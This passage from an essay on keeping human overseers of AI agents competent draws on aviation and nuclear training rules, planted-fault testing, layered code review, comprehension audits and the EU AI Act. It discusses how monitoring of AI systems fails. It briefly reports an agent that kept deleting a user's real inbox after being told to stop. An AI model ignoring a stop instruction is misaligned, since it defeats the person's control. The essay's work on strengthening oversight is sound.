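The second objection is that better explanations and records of what the agent did will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but note that explanations can be wrong and that people rarely read them closely. The experiment with planted commands supports them, because most testers approved the commands even though they were clearly dangerous. A tool that described the effects of each command might still help with the requests that nobody can understand now.

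The third objection is that agents will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that no one has demonstrated this, and that training agents on human preferences relies on the judgment of the same tired people. Their reply addresses perfect agents, but a milder version of the objection is harder to dismiss. If dangerous actions become rare enough, and people catch only one in seven of them, a person clicking "approve" adds little safety even though the agent is far from perfect.

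### Do experienced users watch less?

The best data on whether people adapt come from Anthropic's study of Claude Code use. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for about 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for about ten sessions.

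Anthropic interprets this as users changing how they supervise as they gain experience, from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That would be a sensible way for a busy person to divide their attention.

There are less reassuring explanations for why experienced users interrupt more often. Someone who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so a user who stops approving each action will interrupt more even if they notice no more problems. Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. In the study of 400,000 sessions, prompts from experts in the task set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices. If people with long experience of the tool resemble those experts, and newcomers resemble the novices, then interrupting 9% of turns is roughly 0.75 interruptions per hundred actions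 for experienced users, slightly fewer than the newcomers' rate of about one, which comes from interrupting 5% of turns.

Users often interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those the agent has served well, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

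On Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to run their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people are least involved on the tasks where it is hardest to know what the agent is doing.

Other studies suggest that experienced developers shift their effort instead of giving it up. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), based on 13 observations and a survey of 99 people, found that developers planned carefully and gave agents only a few tasks at a time, but did not always read the code. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers put more work into the plan to have less to supervise later. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, found that how closely people looked depended on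 the importance of the task, the consequences of an action, their trust in the agent and the time they had. Importance and consequences are good reasons to vary one's attention, but time pressure is not.

I think experienced users probably watch differently, and many also watch less. Nobody has shown whether they catch as many mistakes as people who approve every step. Researchers could test this by planting harmless faults in the agents' ordinary work and comparing what newcomers and experienced users catch on projects they care about.

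### Pausing an agent, or giving it a copy

People can safely stop an agent partway through its work, unlike an aircraft in flight, and this difference could invalidate much of the comparison. They can also confine the agent to part of a computer or have it work on a copy. Programmers routinely let an agent change its own copy of a program, and nothing reaches customers until someone accepts the result. Supervising the agent then becomes a review of finished work, with all the time a reviewer has.

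In a sample of nearly a million actions on its public interface, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, although an AI model did the classifying. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day would take about eight such actions. A person supervising the agent could give eight decisions proper thought, if the system correctly identified them.

However, Anthropic describes isolating an agent as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new ability, and the isolation doesn't hold when the agent needs the network or the rest of the computer. Some effects, such as a customer receiving a wrong bill, also can't be rehearsed on a copy. Dana could have the agent convert a copy of the 100,000 accounts and check the totals before the company switched over, but if the real accounts kept changing in the meantime, someone would have to reconcile the two sets.

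The means of stopping the agent also has to work. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had relied on an instruction, which an agent can fail to follow, rather than a limit enforced by other software.

Pausing the agent also helps less than it seems to, because the agent already pauses at every permission request to wait for an answer. The testers who approved the dangerous commands could have stopped to read them. Having the agent work on a copy helps more, because it replaces hundreds of small interruptions with one decision about a result that the person can examine and test. How well they examine it depends, as it does for any reviewer, partly on how much they still know about the work.

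## What keeps a monitor able to judge?

People who monitor machines can lose skill through disuse, miss faults through inattention, or face more output than they can judge. No single remedy solves all three problems. For example, a rest break helps a tired reviewer but won't help one who has forgotten how the program works. Aviation and nuclear regulators have required some remedies for decades, but most remedies for reviewers of AI-written work are still proposals.

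### Practice by hand

Bainbridge's simplest answer to disuse was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This also gives them an up-to-date picture of the plant while they are in control. Bainbridge did not report testing the idea. She expected some readers to find it "laughable", and said their companies would have to provide simulator practice instead.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), citing an increase in manual handling errors, encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights and in training. Gan and Gan report that in 2016 the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots stayed proficient at manual flight, and was not well placed to find out how often they flew manually. The FAA therefore could not tell whether its advice had led to more practice,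 let alone whether pilots flew better as a result.

The FAA bars airline pilots from duty unless they have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days (Code of Federal Regulations, section 121.439, *Pilot qualification*). Pilots who miss this minimum must make three more of each under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated failure of the most critical engine.

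This minimum is easy to check, but it covers only a small part of flying. The pilot at the controls of Air France 447 had made 16 landings in six months. If they were evenly spread, that is about eight in 90 days, well above the American minimum. But he lacked practice flying by hand at high altitude, which landings do not provide.

The rules for nuclear operators require more. Under section 55.53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Conditions of licenses*, operators of US power reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their active status. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of shift work under another operator's direction, including a full tour of the plant, before they resume. Section 55.59 also requires a requalification programme of up to 24 months, a written examination and an annual operating test.

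Operators in a largely automated plant may spend much of a shift watching it, so the required shifts probably preserve their familiarity with the plant's normal behaviour better than their ability to handle an emergency. The operating test partly makes up for this, because it can require them to interpret alarms and handle the controls in abnormal and emergency conditions.

These rules may change. *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), a set of slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists operator licensing rules among those under revision. PRIA's *NRC Seeks to Incorporate Latest IEEE Safety Standards for Nukes* gives 9 November 2026 as the deadline for comments on the proposal.

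The evidence for practice by hand is reasonable but indirect. Pilots who have flown more recently fly better by hand, and people who occasionally use a skill lose it more slowly. But nobody seems to have compared similar operators with and without a required minimum amount of practice, so it is unclear whether three landings or seven shifts are enough.

Code reviewers could practise by hand more easily than operators can, because a clumsy function endangers nobody while it awaits review. What they practise matters more than how long they practise. The 747 pilots kept their hand-flying skills, which most of them practised, but struggled with navigation, which none of them practised. Similarly, a programmer who writes routine code by hand once a week might keep few of the skills that reviewing requires. Diagnosing a bug or planning a change without AI would probably preserve more of them.

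### Simulators and unknown faults

Simulators also counter disuse, and they let people practise on faults that may never occur during their careers. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people needed a realistic one to learn accurate, fast reactions. The plant itself has to respond automatically to the fastest failures. In somewhat slower ones, operators could use well-practised manual responses to "buy time" while they worked out what was happening. The extra time would also partly answer the premise about the plant's current state.

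But nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and even when engineers can predict a fault, they may not know how the plant would behave. The nuclear rules require a simulator to respond correctly only to the conditions its makers designed it for. The Three Mile Island training simulator, for example, could not reproduce the readings that misled the operators.

Bainbridge wanted simulators to teach general strategies, using faults that the trainer knows about but the trainee does not. She thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. The 747 study gives her concern some support, since pilots whose refresher training had covered puzzling instrument readings handled the researchers' faults no better than other pilots. In medicine, Gan and Gan cite a meta-analysis in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills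 better than traditional training did. This is good evidence that simulators can teach known skills, but it doesn't show that they prepare people for surprises.

Reviewers could train on an archive of old work with known faults, much as reactor operators train on a simulator. A software company has years of changes that turned out to be wrong and can show them to reviewers exactly as they first appeared. Such an archive is cheaper and more realistic than a model of a reactor. But the company would need to add to it regularly, because a new AI model may make different mistakes from the old one.

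### Planting faults in real work

A company can also plant known errors in the work that people review every day. Mitchell and colleagues recommend doing this with an agent's output and treating missed errors as a sign that the overseer needs a break, a different task or retraining. This mainly addresses the attention premise. If the company promptly tells reviewers what they missed, it also gives them feedback that ordinary reviewing seldom provides.

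Planted faults could also counteract the effect of rarity. In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 items were faulty, only about 14% of the checker's flags were right. If the company adds 40 items with planted faults, that rises to about 45%, and the checker has less reason to assume that a suspicious item is probably fine. The checker also has 4% more items to check.

Bainbridge warned against a similar idea. People often proposed artificially raising the rate of signals to keep operators alert, but she thought that raising the computer's failure rate would make operators stop trusting it. She described a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

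The laboratory evidence is more encouraging, because people caught far more of the faults that automation missed when its reliability alternated between high and low. But an experiment lasting a few hours cannot show how trust changes over a year. A company could reduce the danger by telling reviewers that it plants faults after the AI system has finished, so that finding one is no reason to think worse of the system. It would also have to keep these faults from reaching customers.

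Planted faults can measure a reviewer's ability as well as keep them alert, if the test also counts false alarms. Otherwise someone who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test must also be fairly large. Gan and Gan's formulas imply that if a reviewer's true detection rate is 50% at a 5% false-alarm rate, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could give an estimate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. Much of this uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which a small test measures poorly. The test also covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

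### Who notices when the alarm fails?

Bainbridge asked who notices when automatic alarms stop working. She suggested "if necessary even alarms on alarms", but a second alarm seems to have the same problem, because somebody would have to watch that one too.

However, two checks need not fail at the same time. Suppose each of two alarms is out of order 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, and each signals when the other stops working. Having both alarms instead of one would cut the time the plant is unprotected from about 88 hours a year to less than one. Nobody has to watch the alarms continuously, though someone should still test them.

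This works only if the causes are unrelated. If both alarms use the same power supply, one power failure can silence both. A second AI system may share the first one's weakness, for example because both rely on the same incorrect reference material. The tests for Dana's billing change passed because the AI system had written both the code and the tests from the same mistaken rule. Comparing the new bills with ones the old program had produced correctly would have been a more independent check.

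A check can also fail while the work continues. Gan and Gan note that a program can compile even when the software that scans it for faults has failed to analyse it. Programmers might then assume that the scan found no faults. Designers can prevent this by treating a missing result as a failed check. This follows Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously. She also wanted automatic controllers to report unusual movements in their own settings, so that their adjustments would not hide a slowly blocking pipe.

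Bainbridge proposed a different remedy for the problem that the machine is more capable than the person judging it. If a person must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods the person can follow, at a pace they can follow, even when this is technically less efficient. Similarly, an AI system could write a program in small, conventional steps. The reviewer could then trace a disagreement to a particular step, but the company would lose some of the speed it had gained by using the system.

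### Layered supervision

Software teams already combine several kinds of check. Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners about how they supervise AI-written code, and identified three layers:

- **Preventive guardrails:** written specifications, plans and conventions that guide the AI system before it produces anything.
- **Executable guardrails:** tests and other automatic checks that run on the code however it was produced.
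- **Human oversight:** people judge the overall design, the trade-offs and whether anyone will be able to maintain the result.

One practitioner said reviewing AI-written code took three to four times as long as generating it, and that two-thirds of the time now went into refining the specification. Another argued that any rule that matters should become an automatic check. Reviewers can then stop looking for faults that a machine finds reliably and concentrate on the rest. Such checks address the attention premise and part of the volume problem.

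It does not maintain the knowledge that the third layer needs. The practitioners said architectural judgement was already scarce, and some worried about how less experienced developers would acquire it. One described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why". Another described a project where AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review, until the team had to scrap and rebuild a substantial feature.

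Stolze and Strässle reported what five practitioners said they do, but did not measure whether layers of review catch more faults. One of the five later became a co-author, and another thought his team's methods would probably not transfer to old, inconsistent programs. The approach is a sensible way to organise review and suits software well, but there is little evidence that it works. It suits reports less well, because few of the judgements in a strategy paper can become automatic tests.

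### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Each automatic check that works well also makes human skill less valuable while it is working. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of this effect. An organisation needs to detect a certain kind of error. It gets evidence from people's basic ability, from their specialist skill and from an automated checker, and the three amounts add up:

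*evidence = 0.25 + skill + checker's contribution*

If reviewers may wrongly flag 5% of sound items, the chance of detecting an error is

*detection = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)*

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Extra evidence helps less and less once detection is nearly certain.

For example, for people with a skill of 0.48, one more unit of skill raises detection from about 21% to 37% with no checker, from about 53% to 64% with a weak checker that contributes 2.25, and from 99.3% to 99.5% with an excellent checker that contributes 16.

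Practice and training cost money, so an organisation with an excellent checker has little reason to pay for them except as insurance. Gan and Gan calculated how much skill an organisation would keep if it minimised its total costs, including all the harm from missed errors. They then switched the checker off after a long period of normal work.

| | Weakest checker | Middle checker | Best checker |
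|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Detection while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Detection ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model with chosen inputs, not from measurements of any organisation. They show that skill can decline without neglect, because the model's managers foresee the loss and accept it. Managers who bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the middle checker, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

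Averaged over the periods when the checker works and when it fails, the organisation with the best checker still misses fewer errors (8.8%) than the one with the weakest (15.0%). The better checker is therefore worth buying, despite the weaker reserve, for someone who cares only about the total number of errors, but not for someone who needs protection at every moment. This is because an attacker could wait for the checker to fail, and a software change could disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time.

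An organisation can keep the better checker and still require reviewers to have enough skill to detect half of the errors during any checker failure. In the model, this requirement adds about 15% to the costs of the organisation with the best checker. Reviewers can also become more suspicious while the checker is down. If they accept false alarms on 20% of sound items instead of 5%, initial detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any extra skill. This suits written work better than a plant that has to keep running, because written work can usually wait.

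The model depends heavily on the assumption that people and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, for example by showing evidence that an expert can interpret but a novice cannot. The model also assumes that people know about the checker's failure. If the checker stops detecting errors but still appears to work, nobody starts retraining or becomes more suspicious.

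### How much skill to keep in reserve

An organisation that waits until the checker fails to retrain its people must rely on their existing skill, which keeps fading, until the training takes effect. In a simple example from Gan and Gan, the organisation needs a skill level of 1 and loses 10% of its skill each period. Training that begins when the checker fails first helps four periods later, so existing skill must cover the moment of failure and the next three periods.

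| Periods since the checker failed | Starting at 1 | Starting at 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

An organisation that starts with exactly what it needs falls short after one period. To still have the required 1 in the last period, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. If training took eight periods to help, it would have to start with 1/0.9⁷, or about 2.09.

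The 10% is invented, but it gives a rough idea of scale. In the large meta-analysis of movement skills, gains in accuracy halved in about six and a half months without practice, which at a constant rate is about 10% a month. Reviewing uses different skills, and Gan and Gan measure skill on a different scale, so a company would have to estimate its own rate. People who check work by hand during the failure also get practice, which would reduce the reserve they need.

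The calculation matters most for companies that plan to rely on former experts. Staff who once knew a program can serve as a reserve only if they will retain enough of their knowledge until help arrives.

### Pauses, rotation and a first opinion

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the people who do it, and they list many ways to support overseers. One is to have the overseer record a view before seeing the AI system's recommendation. This makes deference less likely and counters disuse by making the person practise judging. The idea has modest support from the experiment in which maritime students did better when they had to enter the values themselves.

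A reviewer who works out every answer before looking at the AI's saves no time by using AI, so this method suits a sample of the work or a few important decisions. For instance, before opening an AI-written change to the billing program, Dana could spend five minutes listing the parts it should affect. If she listed refunds and the change did not affect them, she would know to check there.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest deliberate pauses at important moments, with questions such as "what evidence would change your mind?" These could help people who approve without reading. But Bainbridge's operators could log a temperature without noticing what it was, and a reviewer could likewise learn to type a plausible answer without thinking. Reviewers who saw the question fifty times a day would probably just click through it. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people like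 systems that reduce overreliance less, so companies may be tempted to remove the pauses.

Breaks and shifts help monitors stay attentive, at least when they are tired. Moving reviewers from one stream of AI-written work to another relieves monotony. Rotation can also give them practice doing the work by hand if they alternate between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

Employers could monitor the overseers too. If someone spends less and less time on each review but keeps approving at the same rate, their attention may be slipping. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers who know about the measure may change their behavior to satisfy it. They can easily leave a page open for longer, for example. Employers could instead remove targets that reward volume, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving work.

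Researchers have studied some of these measures separately, but Mitchell and colleagues only propose them and did not test them together on people who oversee agents. Most are easy to try with reviewers. They would help most where people still have the knowledge to judge but are not using it.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose directly testing whether people at leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code, understand the AI-written work they are responsible for. Their plan addresses the disuse premise, and also the dependence premise to the extent that judging work requires understanding it.

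In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research or software and study it. They then call in its contributors at short notice for a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, much like a thesis defence. The contributors must explain the design, how the software behaves, why they made their main choices and how the work can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer. At least one contributor must understand each important aspect, but they don't have to explain things about AI models that no one in the field understands.

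If the team fails, it stops developing that work, and the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team fixes the problem. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. Bodkin and colleagues don't want individuals punished, because people who fear for their jobs will cram or hide what they don't know. When an expert leaves, colleagues who keep building on an important system would have about two months to regain an understanding of it.

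A company would not need to audit everything. If a share *f* of its projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If a quarter of projects are failing, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If one in twenty is failing, the chance is only 58%, and the company would need 90 audits to reach 99%. Random audits are therefore good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but can easily miss a few badly understood projects.

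Counting reviews would be easier than measuring how much reviewers comment, but less informative. In the open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, people outside the heavily automated accounts kept reviewing about 80% of changes with no detected AI use, but comments per line on those changes fell by more than half between early 2024 and mid-2026.

Nobody has yet piloted a comprehension audit. A team that can explain its work may still miss faults in it, so including planted errors would make an audit more thorough. A team could also pass because one member understands everything, then lose that understanding when that person resigns. The auditors need the same scarce knowledge, and Bainbridge's point about the supervisor applies to them, because they cannot judge what others understand if they no longer do such work themselves.

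Outside leading AI companies, a full audit would often cost too much. A manager could run a smaller version by occasionally asking a reviewer to explain an approved change without notes. This would at least distinguish reviewers who had understood the change from those who had only clicked "approve".

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems that it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14). The overseers must be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output and override it, and the design must help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

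These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Much of the AI-written code and text that people review will probably fall outside both groups.

The Act covers several of Bainbridge's premises in principle. Its provision on awareness of automation bias concerns deference, and its competence requirement concerns knowledge. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify their competence for a period when an automated check is unavailable. An overseer could be fully competent when appointed and much less so five years later.

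For a more specific requirement, Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts of the rules for reactor operators: a minimum amount of checking without the automated checker, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. At Dana's company, each reviewer might check 20 changes a quarter without automated help, take a yearly test with planted faults, and work alongside a practised colleague for a while after falling short of the 20.

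The 20 is a guess. To set it properly, the company would need to know how much unaided checking keeps detection above a chosen level, and nobody has measured that for people who review AI-written work.
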